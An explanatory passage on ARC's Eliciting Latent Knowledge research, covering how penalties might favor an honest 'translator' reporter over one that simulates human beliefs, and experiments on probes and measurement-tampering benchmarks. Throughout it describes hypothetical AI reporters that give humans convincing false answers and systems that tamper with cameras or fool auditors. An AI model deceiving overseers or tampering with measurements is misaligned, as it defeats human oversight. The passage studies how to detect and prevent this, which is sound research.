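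Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, suggests asking separately when we should believe that things will go badly and when we should focus on worlds where they do. ARC can tell a failure story about a reporter in order to focus on such worlds, without claiming that the story is likely. Counting the story is then a decision about which problems to work on rather than an empirical bet.

### Assumptions that help the builder or the breaker

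In some rounds, whether a proposal survives depends on other assumptions as well as the plausibility rule. If one of these assumptions is false, the consequences depend on which one it is.

| Assumption | Kind | Favors | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheme that fails for simple reasoning also fails for complex reasoning | Empirical claim about networks | Breaker | ARC rejects a scheme that would have worked |
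| A solution must cost little more than ordinary training | Requirement, motivated by a forecast about developers | Breaker | ARC rejects a safe scheme that people would have paid for |
| Clear-cut factual questions are enough for safety | Partly philosophical, partly empirical | Builder | People trust an AI that can still manipulate them |
| People with aligned AI can match the influence of unaligned AI | Empirical claim about the world | Builder | People lose control even though their own AI is honest |
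| Labels contain no errors | Granted for argument's sake | Builder | No harm unless someone relies on a winning strategy |
| Debate and amplification work | Granted for argument's sake | Builder | No harm unless someone relies on a winning strategy |

False assumptions are more dangerous when they favor the builder, because they can lead to wrongly accepting a strategy, which is worse than wrongly rejecting one.

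### From simple reasoning to complex reasoning

Many people object that Christiano's stories involve very unrealistic models. The networks in these stories simulate low-level physics or deduce conclusions from a set of axioms. Christiano agrees that real networks won't learn anything so tidy, but he expects them to use many of the same ingredients, such as steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating.

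In *My research methodology*, he mainly replies that he hasn't seen an alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complex. A bigger and messier network is more likely to have *some* part with a desirable property, such as a few neurons that people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in *every* part. He also asks us to imagine that the simple models are very capable, and would dismiss a failure story that only works because the model is too weak.

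This is a good reply to a scheme that needs every part of a network to be well behaved, but it is less convincing against a scheme that needs only one good part. A messy network might represent the diamond's location in several places, and a reporter could be honest about the diamond if training reliably found a representation that was easy to read. Christiano's claim that no scheme benefits from complexity is also based on what he had seen by 2021, and a new scheme could be a counterexample.

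Christiano and colleagues accept that messiness might change *when* a method fails. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works up to 10⁹ parameters in a Bayes net and up to 10¹² in a realistic network, because most of the realistic network's parameters don't belong to a single model of the world. The extra factor of a thousand might be very useful in practice, but it doesn't help ARC, which wants a method that works at any scale.

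Christiano thinks it more plausible that a scheme would work for simple reasoning and fail for complex reasoning than the reverse, so he would move on to harder cases after solving the simple ones. If he instead took success on a Bayes net as evidence that a real network was safe, he would be making an empirical bet.

### The limit on cost

The ELK report's limit on computation applies to training a model as well as running it. Ideally, as ordinary training uses more computation, the extra computation needed for honesty would become a smaller fraction of it.

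Christiano and colleagues want this limit because someone may build an unsafe version if the safe one costs much more. This is a forecast about how companies and governments will behave, but ARC doesn't have to be confident in it. Shlegeris notes that researchers can look for competitive methods without believing that useful global coordination won't happen. They may want a method that doesn't depend on coordination.

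The limit decided the round in which the builder relied on debate and amplification. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, a form of amplification) questions whether cost is the main objection to them. Its writer guesses that the ELK researchers care about competitiveness because it matters in the real world, and that they never fully worked it into the SmartVault story.

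The builder lost that round because of a possible fact about the resources required, which nobody has measured. Accepting a strategy would also require measurements, since Christiano expects most schemes to depend on some quantities found by experiment. *My research methodology* suggests that some of these should be easy to check. If a scheme needs models to learn certain human preferences "easily enough", and the models of 2021 can do so, later models probably can too.

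The cost of alignment is harder to extrapolate. Theorists might prove that aligned training is harder by only a bounded amount without learning whether it costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as ordinary training. For a $100 million training run, this is the difference between $101 million and $10.1 billion. Measurements on small models would help, but the ratio could change with scale. A strategy could therefore survive every failure story and still require an empirical bet on cost.

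### Whether clear-cut questions are enough

The breaker wins only with an answer that is unambiguously wrong about something people understand. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that honest answers to such narrow questions would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. People also shouldn't need answers about borderline cases, because by the time it is unclear whether they are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

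"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sketches how narrow answers could guide an AI's decisions. A person considers possible versions of themselves a day from now, asks the AI what happened to each, and chooses the one they would most trust to decide for them. They might prefer a version who has eaten to one who missed a meal. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and this continues until a much wiser delegate can judge the AI's actions by their long-term consequences. The AI predicts all these choices in advance, though it doesn't need much detail.

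A narrow reporter can miss some alarming events. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks him to pick a random number. The reporter is allowed to attribute his answer to chance, because people have no better explanation of why someone picks 7. But if the machines make Bob say "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France, the reporter must not claim that he answered because he learned it in school.

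Omissions like the first one could matter. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person devotes their life to making paperclips because of it. They might look back and notice nothing wrong. The authors hope that AI could instead compare many possible versions of this person. Beforehand, the person wouldn't have cared much which advertisement they saw, but almost all the versions who saw a different one would think that devoting their life to paperclips was a bad idea.

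This comparison requires the AI to say what would have happened if other people had acted differently, which the authors think may remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow ELK. The comparison could also go wrong if most possible atmospheres slowly drove people crazy, because sanity would then be an anomaly relative to the average over atmospheres. The authors would want the AI to favor conditions like those humans are adapted to, which requires further judgment about which changes are dangerous.

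Restricting counterexamples to narrow questions is reasonable, because a strategy that fails on clear cases isn't ready for subtle ones. It is much riskier to conclude that a strategy is safe because it passes this test. The strategy could handle every failure story the breaker is allowed to tell and still leave people open to manipulation that the restriction excludes.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

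Waiting for wiser future selves is also a bad plan if people who wait lose out to AI systems that don't. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, supposes that they won't lose out, because for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if it is useful for many different goals, so people can acquire it before they decide what they want.

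The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where some proofs show that one player could adopt any winning strategy the other player had. Suppose people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups that each copy the unaligned AI's strategy, and should then expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he might add an assumption when every algorithm looks doomed and he can't think of a new one. He goes back to the failure stories and works out their implications. If these conflict with something he believes about the world, he may state that belief as an assumption and discard every story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, under which a breaker can no longer object that an honest and cautious AI would inevitably lose to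 a ruthless one.

Wei Dai, commenting on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, thinks "assumption" is a misleading word for something researchers should be trying to make true. Christiano replies that he meant it as a premise for arguments of the form "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome", and that he would welcome a better name for the goal. Dai also doubts that strategy-stealing should be a default premise. An AI that respects its users' short-term preferences will also respect some of their mistakes, and an unaligned competitor could exploit those mistakes. Christiano shares some of this concern and worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

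Strategy-stealing is a claim about competition and human behavior rather than about what networks learn, so it isn't the usual kind of empirical bet. It can still be false, and people who relied on it could then lose control of the future.

The rule also doesn't limit researchers to assumptions of this kind. Another commenter on *My research methodology* describes an AI with safety interlocks that make it easier to oversee. The AI might mistakenly predict that an action will leave its hardware untouched when the action would in fact remove the interlocks. The commenter assumes that such mistakes are very unlikely, and asks whether Christiano's method would allow this assumption. The assumption is an empirical bet on a trained model's predictions, and Christiano's description of the method doesn't clearly exclude it. He says that researchers should talk concretely about any assumption they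 use to dismiss a story, so the bet would at least be stated openly.

### Premises granted for the sake of argument

ARC lets the builder assume that labels are error-free and that debate and amplification work, though it doesn't expect either in reality. If a strategy won under these assumptions, the builder would still have to show how to make them true.

This could be demanding for labels, because errors favor the human simulator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expects such errors to be a problem for sufficiently powerful AI. Christiano and colleagues think there are many promising ways to remove or tolerate them. Training could penalize an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and an AI critic could point out how they might be wrong. People could then keep only the cases where they were extremely confident, perhaps with an error rate of one in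 a billion.

Training on fewer labels would help as well. If 10,000 labels were enough to find the translator, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce one mistake on average, so the rate would have to be well below that. The method for learning from fewer labels would also have to avoid favoring the simulator.

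## Whether direct translation must be simpler than human simulation

With perfect labels, the translator and the simulator get the same score, so which one training produces must depend on something else. Simplicity is an obvious candidate. The program that finds a diamond on a grid of points is very short, so a reader could easily conclude that ARC expects translation to be simpler than modeling a person. If ARC's research depended on translation being simpler, it would rest on an empirical bet about how networks represent the world.

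ARC doesn't assume that direct translation is simpler than human simulation. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes this as the hope behind simply training an AI on questions that humans can answer. That might work if "there is some simple way to translate" the AI's model of the world into ordinary language. After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expected some strategy to make smart enough models generalize honestly. This made him more eager to look for cases where the models wouldn't. Christiano and colleagues consider simplicity as one of several proposals for breaking the tie between direct translation and human simulation, and they reject it.

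### Penalizing complexity

Each proposal adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

λ sets how much the penalty counts. When the two reporters have the same answer loss, training favors the one with the lower penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is lower for the translator for any predictor.

The case for penalizing complexity is that a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, including how diamonds, robbers and cameras affect one another. A translator only needs a rule for finding each of these things in the predictor. Christiano writes out the comparison in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The AI's world model consists of possible histories s′, a probability distribution P′ over them, and a function O′ that gives the observations each history would produce. The human's model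 has its own s, P and O. Given a question q and observations ω, the reporters compute:

- translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))
- simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The correspondence c maps the AI's histories into human terms. Training has to find c to produce the translator, and has to find P and O to produce the simulator.

ARC's pseudocode measures complexity by the sum of the reporter's squared weights. Developers could use other measures, or stop training early, but Christiano and colleagues leave the choice open because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially all of them. As developers build larger predictors, c can keep growing while P and O stay the same. Suppose someone asks how many people are in the room, and the predictor models physics at a lower level than humans do. The more layers of abstraction (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields) separate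 the predictor's model from the human one, the more complicated the translation may become.

As an invented example, suppose describing a simulator takes 1,000,000 bits, regardless of how the predictor works. A translator has to cover 40 human concepts, and each takes 5,000 bits for every layer between the two world models.

| Layers | Translator | Simulator | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Translator |
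| 5 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Tie |
| 8 | 1,600,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Simulator |

The questions, labels and penalty are the same in every row, so a developer could not tell from the reporter's answers during training which row applied.

One could instead train a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator for a single concept needs only 5,000 bits per layer, while a simulator still needs most of its million bits, because answering even one question well can draw on the whole human model. The two are then equally complex at 200 layers instead of 5. This might help a great deal in practice, but it doesn't satisfy ARC, because there is no obvious upper bound on how complicated the translation could become. The authors concede that the translation can't keep getting more complex in the physics example, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they expect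 that other mismatches could have the same effect, and they find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing networks.

An appendix considers Conway's Game of Life, where the right translation is clear. The game is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbors they have. The predictor knows the rules and tracks individual cells. The humans see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and from these counts they have inferred a few kinds of object, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. A simulator stores how the objects behave. If this description grows more slowly, as the appendix assumes, the simulator may be simpler when the objects are large enough.

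In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano says he isn't very confident that honest answering is the more complex policy in reality, and he lists the hope that c is simple after all as one way out. A correspondence between the two models also contains a lot of information about the human one, so once training has found c, part of P and O might add no further complexity. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a later post about a chatbot trained on human feedback, argues that saying what the user believes is about as simple as honesty and predicts reward better. These informal arguments don't settle which reporter is simpler. ARC can reject the complexity penalty anyway, because its counterexample only requires that translation *could* be more complex.

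The simulator could also be simpler than the table suggests. A good predictor already models people, and a reporter trained alongside it could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues mostly ignore this possibility because preventing reuse wouldn't stop a reporter from learning its own model of people.

### Keeping a reporter honest as the predictor grows

Some entrants in ARC's prize contest proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors and penalizing only the change from one reporter to the next. In the invented example, the translator is the simpler reporter at 3 layers. Updating it for one more layer takes 200,000 bits, while replacing it with a simulator takes 1,000,000. The penalty would therefore still favor the translator at 8 layers, even though the simulator is the simpler reporter there.

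The Alignment Research Center links this proposal to a common view among machine learning researchers, that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest because staying honest takes only small updates. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally new way of predicting, with no obvious intermediate steps. A predictor of the Game of Life might switch from modeling moving objects to modeling cells. It could do this smoothly by averaging the two predictions and slowly giving more weight to the new one. But the reporter needs a whole new translation as soon as the new method has any weight. If the new method is 8 layers away from human concepts, translating it takes 1,600,000 bits at once, while simulating a human for that part takes 1,000,000. The likely result is a reporter that translates some parts of the predictor and simulates a human for the rest.

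### Penalizing computation time

A simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even a single question, whereas a translator may be able to look up something that the predictor has already worked out. This suggests penalizing the time a reporter takes:

penalty = time when the reporter finishes − time when it starts

In practice, developers would calculate the time from the network's architecture and the input, which gives them a quantity that gradient descent can reduce.

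Large predictors seem to cause the same problem as before. Suppose a predictor has 10¹³ nodes, and a translator has to spend one step on every thousandth node to answer a question, which takes 10 billion steps. If a simulator can do the human's inference in a billion steps (both step counts are invented), it is ten times faster than the translator.

However, the simulator's time isn't really fixed, because it can only approximate inference in the human net, and its approximation improves with more time. The translator can reuse the predictor's inference. A larger predictor does more of this inference, so the translator's advantage may grow as AI improves.

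The breaker replies that the training questions may not be hard enough for this to matter. If a simulator can answer all of them in a fixed amount of time, translation again becomes slower once the predictor is large enough. Adding arbitrarily hard problems doesn't necessarily help. If the camera shows an encrypted message, for example, the predictor may be no better at decrypting it than a simulator. The builder needs questions that are very hard for a simulator but easy for anyone who knows what really happened. Translation also has to be the most efficient way to save time, because training could instead find another shortcut that makes the simulator faster.

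Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones. They can't rule out a clever dataset that gives translation a large enough advantage. They would also be happy with a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter uses translation as one of its steps, because they think this would solve the hardest part of the problem.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, is more skeptical. He argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough penalty on time favors a lookup table, which simply stores the training answers and is useless for new questions. To avoid this, developers would have to penalize complexity as well:

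penalty = description length + μ × time

But then the translator's complexity matters again. In the invented example, the translator is 600,000 bits longer than the simulator at 8 layers and 3,000,000 bits longer at 20. The time the translator saves, multiplied by μ, has to make up this difference. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also warns that the simulator could win "without very careful adjustment".

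Hubinger considers measuring a reporter by the number of logic gates in its circuit, which avoids the choice of μ because each gate adds to both the description and the computation. He sees no clear reason why this particular balance would favor the translator, and no strong reason why it wouldn't. A commenter suggests another way to discourage lookup tables: count the space and time that a circuit's wires take up, so that a giant table becomes slow to use. Hubinger thinks favoring speed probably makes AI safer but may also make it less capable.

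### Penalizing late variables

The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. A human simulator depends on it, while a direct translator could read the diamond's location from an earlier step. One could therefore let the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to read, and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. The penalty also has to include the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo everything else without penalty.

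ARC's pseudocode does this by taking away the predictor's finished description of the world, z. The reporter gets only the early video, the actions, and the random noise ε from which the predictor generated z:

answer = reporter(question, ε, early video, actions)

penalty = time the reporter takes

A reporter that uses a variable in z has to recompute that variable and everything it depends on, so using late variables takes more computation than using early ones.

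Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen rips long after the robber has left. A direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as it has computed the theft, but a human simulator has to continue until it has computed whether anything on the video will reveal it.

The breaker describes a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will believe that it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty may favor a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will miss the theft.

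Several contest entrants suggested limiting how many of the predictor's activations the reporter may read. The Alignment Research Center had a different objection to each version:

- **The reporter chooses what to read:** it may need fewer activations to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true, so the robber example still applies.
- **It reads the same activations every time:** a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of claims, and nobody may be able to say in advance where on the list a given fact will be.
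- **It reads a random selection:** if a simulator needs far fewer activations than a translator, almost any selection that allows translation also allows simulation.

Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state so that the reporter could still answer questions but couldn't reconstruct the video. The counterexample is that the most compact state may record just what a human would believe, because this leaves out everything that means nothing to people. ARC was not sure that such a compressor was feasible, since the most naive method would have to list every possible world. It thought that the proposal did make a bad reporter's job harder, and that defeating it required a further pessimistic assumption.

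Abram Demski suggested using the reporter to ask what would have happened if some answer had been different. Training makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that produces the new answer, recomputes everything that depends on the change, and has people judge whether the reporter's other answers are plausible. ARC's bad reporter treats one part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. When the signal has been altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the hypothetical and simulates a human answering questions about it. Altering the signal is a much smaller change to the predictor's state than moving the diamond, so training alters the signal, and the answers look plausible.

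### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, and it will produce gibberish if those nodes mean something else. A simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues suggest adding a term for this:

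penalty = complexity of the reporter + log(number of predictors it works with)

A reporter works with a predictor, roughly, if its answers look plausible to a human given the predictions. Picking out one of *N* equally likely predictors takes log₂ *N* bits, which explains the logarithm, so the two terms together are roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reporter and then the predictor. A translator's parameters also reveal a lot about the predictor, because they describe how human concepts appear in it. Christiano had used a similar idea in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, where he hoped that the complexity of honest answering could "pay for itself" by narrowing down the possible models of humans.

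In the invented example, suppose the predictor takes 3,000,000 bits to describe. A simulator's description contains almost no information about the predictor, so the total is about 1,000,000 + 3,000,000 = 4,000,000 bits. At 8 layers, a translator takes 1,600,000 bits. In the best case, all of these also describe the predictor, which leaves 1,400,000 bits to specify, for a total of 3,000,000. The translator then has the lower total, although it is the more complex reporter.

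The breaker responds with a simulator that has memorized the predictor and gives nonsensical answers when attached to any other. It works with exactly one predictor, so the second term is zero, but the memorized predictor adds to its complexity. With a 3,000,000-bit predictor, its total is still 4,000,000, which is worse than the translator's 1,600,000. With a predictor that takes only 200,000 bits to describe, its total is 1,200,000, which beats the translator. Even in the best case, the translator wins only if the predictor takes more than 600,000 bits to describe, which is the difference in complexity between the translator and a simulator without the memorized predictor.

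A predictor can be enormous and still simple to describe if it reuses the same parameters many times. For example, a model of low-level physics has a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that such a predictor also has to encode which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start, including those that make up people, and therefore all its knowledge of psychology. This might make it too complex for the counterexample to work. The report says this probably doesn't save the proposal, because a simulator describes the human part of the predictor just as well as a translator does, but that the question isn't completely settled.

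Nobody could count the predictors that a reporter works with, so ARC's pseudocode estimates how hard they are to find. For a predictor with weights θ, let

L(θ) = inconsistency with the reporter + ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Starting from the real predictor, training searches for an alternative with the lowest L. The penalty is then

L(real predictor) − L(alternative) + ‖reporter‖².

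If a much simpler predictor would work equally well with the reporter, the difference and the penalty are both large. The search also has to check conditional probabilities, because otherwise it may return a trivial predictor that assigns zero probability to anything interesting happening.

Two contest proposals also penalized reporters that were easy to adapt to many predictors. The Alignment Research Center answered with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to take apart. Adapting an obfuscated simulator could be as hard as learning a new one. Obfuscation also defeats proposals that penalize a reporter for being useful to another model that predicts human behavior.

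### Penalizing inconsistent answers

A simulator gives a convincing answer about each episode separately, so its answers about different episodes may be inconsistent. Suppose two episodes have nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter describes tampering only in that episode, it may be simulating a human.

Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example with probabilities. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. Over a range of episodes, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some actions have an innocent-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, that helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this and assigns a 49% chance to tampering when X is present. A human who notices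 X still assigns it 1%. When X is present, the predictor assigns about a 50% chance to the diamond looking safe, while the human assigns about 2%.

A simulator takes the 50% from the predictor's videos and explains it as a human would. When the diamond looks safe, either the SmartVault stopped the robber or it tampered with the camera, and a human considers these equally likely. The simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost no chance of both. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. A translator reports 49% and 1%, with no such negative correlation (the example stipulates that the events really are independent). Training could penalize the suspicious correlation as follows:

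1. Choose some quantity and list its possible values. Here the quantity is which of four statements are true: X is present, there was tampering, the diamond is safe, and the diamond looks safe. This gives 16 combinations.
2. Run the predictor on many inputs and have the reporter say which value applies each time.
3. Have a human judge how implausible the resulting distribution is, and use this as the penalty.

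A bad reporter can pass this check by starting with a human simulation, looking for correlations that would seem suspicious, and changing its answers to push those correlations the other way. It might then look even more consistent than a translator. The authors suspect that some method of this kind always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

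The method might still be slower than translation. Most of its computation depends on the size of the human's model, which doesn't grow with the predictor, but the reporter also has to determine in which direction the human is wrong, and the obvious way to do that is to run the huge predictor several times. The breaker avoids this by supposing that a model of intermediate size exists. If the human net has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* might reveal the human's errors, and the reporter could run it many times with a tiny fraction of the computation that translation needs.

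"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls its general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and considers it quite possible that some check gives direct translation a large computational advantage. It compares these checks to questioning witnesses who can't communicate. A single witness can work out the most convincing lie, but two witnesses may find it enormously harder to keep a false story consistent when neither knows what the other was asked. Similarly, if training chooses sets of episodes at random, a reporter that is given one episode has no information about which others its answer must be consistent with.

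Rewarding reporters for answers that vary with the predictor's state is a much weaker idea. It favors a translator over a simulator, which gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter can also earn the reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a different story each time from those that fit the footage.

### What ARC thought was still open

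ARC thus considered some of its own counterexamples weak, particularly those about computation time and consistency. It also thought that penalizing reporters that work with many predictors had significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which seemed to be the typical case. Christiano and colleagues say that several of their techniques can address the simplest version of the counterexample, meaning that the techniques can favor the direct translator over the basic human simulator. The breaker then has to use more elaborate reporters or more unusual predictors.

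One of three ideas in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" for going further is to combine penalties with imitative generalization. If the best-scoring reporter translates but also takes shortcuts, as in the robber example, people with AI assistance could learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces, then use only the translation. The report describes it as plausible, but less than 50% likely, that the penalties could be improved enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a translation in this way.

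Another idea was to make the translator shorter. A reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and search the predictor for something that fits, instead of storing a full definition of "diamond" in the predictor's terms. In the invented example, this would reduce the 5,000 bits per concept and layer. But it is difficult to specify the search so that it doesn't return the human simulator, whose answers also fit the facts.

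The most exciting approach, according to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. A translator's answers might follow this pattern because the predictor has a neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between the two neurons. A simulator's answers follow it largely because the simulator searches for stories that people would find consistent. A penalty could favor reporters whose consistency has a simpler explanation, but the paper has no exact definition of a "reason."

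So ARC did not assume that direct translation is simpler than human simulation, or the reverse. It hoped that some penalty, or combination of penalties, would favor the translator for *every* predictor. This is a research gamble as long as ARC is only looking for such a penalty. Requiring the same penalty or combination to work for every predictor is also much stronger than requiring each predictor to have some penalty that works for it. The low-level physics predictor is useful to the breaker because it can cause trouble for several penalties at once. It has so many nodes that translation may be long and slow, but its laws are simple enough for a bad reporter to memorize.

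### What a developer would be betting on

A developer who used one of these penalties anyway would be making an empirical bet, because whether it favors the translator depends on the predictor and the training data.

| Penalty on | What the developer bets |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating this predictor takes less description than modeling a person |
| Computation time | The training questions are so hard that reusing the predictor's work is faster than any shortcut |
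| Late variables | In training, it never saves time to work out what people will believe before what is true |
| Working with many predictors | The predictor is complex enough to make up for the translator's extra length |
| Inconsistency | No cheap method produces false answers that pass the checks |

The developer could measure the penalty of the reporter that training produced. But to know whether the translator would have scored better, they would need the translator or a good estimate of its penalty. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Experiments on small models might show that a penalty works for a 3-layer model, but the developer would still have to predict how the translator's penalty grows with the size of the predictor.

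The strength of the penalty, λ, is another bet. Labeling errors lower the simulator's answer loss relative to the translator's. If the difference is *e*, the translator has the lower total loss only when λ times its advantage on the penalty is greater than *e*. Increasing λ helps if the penalty favors the translator, but if λ is too large, training will select a reporter that scores well on the penalty by answering badly.

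A reporter selected in training might also fail on new cases. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger imagines training a model of spheres bouncing in a box, where each sphere collides only with its neighbors during training. A penalty on computation time favors a model that checks only for those collisions, and this model fails once the spheres mix. A reporter could similarly learn to look for the diamond only in places where it was during training. Hubinger adds that more varied training data would reduce this problem.

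He also cites experiments on double descent, in which models just large enough to fit their training data generalize especially badly. Choosing the smallest model that fits would select these models. The evidence is less worrying if developers penalize a network's depth instead of its total size, since networks with a wide range of depths and widths perform about equally well. A commenter objects that the experiments mostly varied width, which barely affects speed.

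If they had to act without a solution, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties, data and architectures, and treat an action as problematic if any of them reported tampering. The developer then doesn't have to know which penalty is right, and needs only one reporter to detect each problem. The argument for trusting a single report of tampering is that a reporter which performs well in training but fails later will most likely fail by giving the answer a human would have given. This argument fails if training rewards any of the reporters for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with the others.

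"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that these methods could plausibly work in practice when the predictor only does inference in an unfamiliar model of the world. A more capable predictor might train further models of its own while making a prediction, and those could contain knowledge that the outer reporter cannot translate. The paper predicts that the methods would "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that do this kind of internal optimization.

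## What experiments show about honest generalization

Researchers can test a bet on generalization by training a reporter on some questions and scoring it on others. In experiments on language models, the reporter is usually a linear probe, a small classifier that judges whether a statement is true from a weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). To tell a translator from a simulator, researchers need questions that the model can answer but that would fool the people who supplied the labels. They also need to know the right answers themselves to score the reporter.

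### Searching for truth without labels

One way to keep a reporter from imitating human judgments is to train it without any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which works on yes-no questions. They append "Yes" to each question, then "No", and record the model's activations both times. A probe turns these into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that each answer is right, and training minimizes

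(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

On ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models. The models' own answers, after calibration, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also showed the models wrong answers to other questions first. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe was therefore not just copying the model's output. But the questions were about things like the sentiment of movie reviews, which people can judge for themselves, so a human simulator would also have passed the test.

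Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss also can't single out truth. Let h be 1 if a question has a given yes-no property and 0 if not. For any such property, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. Many probes therefore tie for the lowest loss, much as the translator and the simulator do on easy questions.

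One experiment tested what probe training finds by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each movie review. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

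Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, even though that result looks like simulating a person. In a subtler test, Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes reproduced Alice's answers about companies, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. Probes trained on correct labels did well in all these experiments, so the criticism applies to searching without labels, whereas ARC's reporter has correct labels for easy questions.

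### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes the closest copy of the SmartVault, a dataset of short programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". A robber might take the diamond while a rock of the same hardness stays behind and altered code fakes the other two measurements.

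The training data has 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. The reporter gets the measurements for both but not the diamond's location in the untrusted programs. Researchers evaluate it by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5. All the measurements are positive in both kinds of success, so a reporter that perfectly predicted the measurements and nothing else would also get 0.5. Researchers can therefore use AUROC to distinguish a translator from a reporter that simulates the sensors.

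On a code model with 350 million parameters, four techniques beat simple baselines such as training only on the trusted programs, which is ARC's easy-question proposal. The paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the true labels. A second dataset consists of stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes plans to fool the auditor. The best technique on these stories was to look for signs of tampering in cases where the measurements disagreed, but it was still far from perfect. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

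No technique did well on a third task, judging whether a program that passes its tests is correct. But even training on the true labels worked poorly, so the model may not have known the answer. Roger and colleagues also created the tampering themselves, so their results show whether a reporter can find a known kind of tampering, but not what the internals of a model that had learned to tamper would look like.

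### Models that make mistakes for Bob

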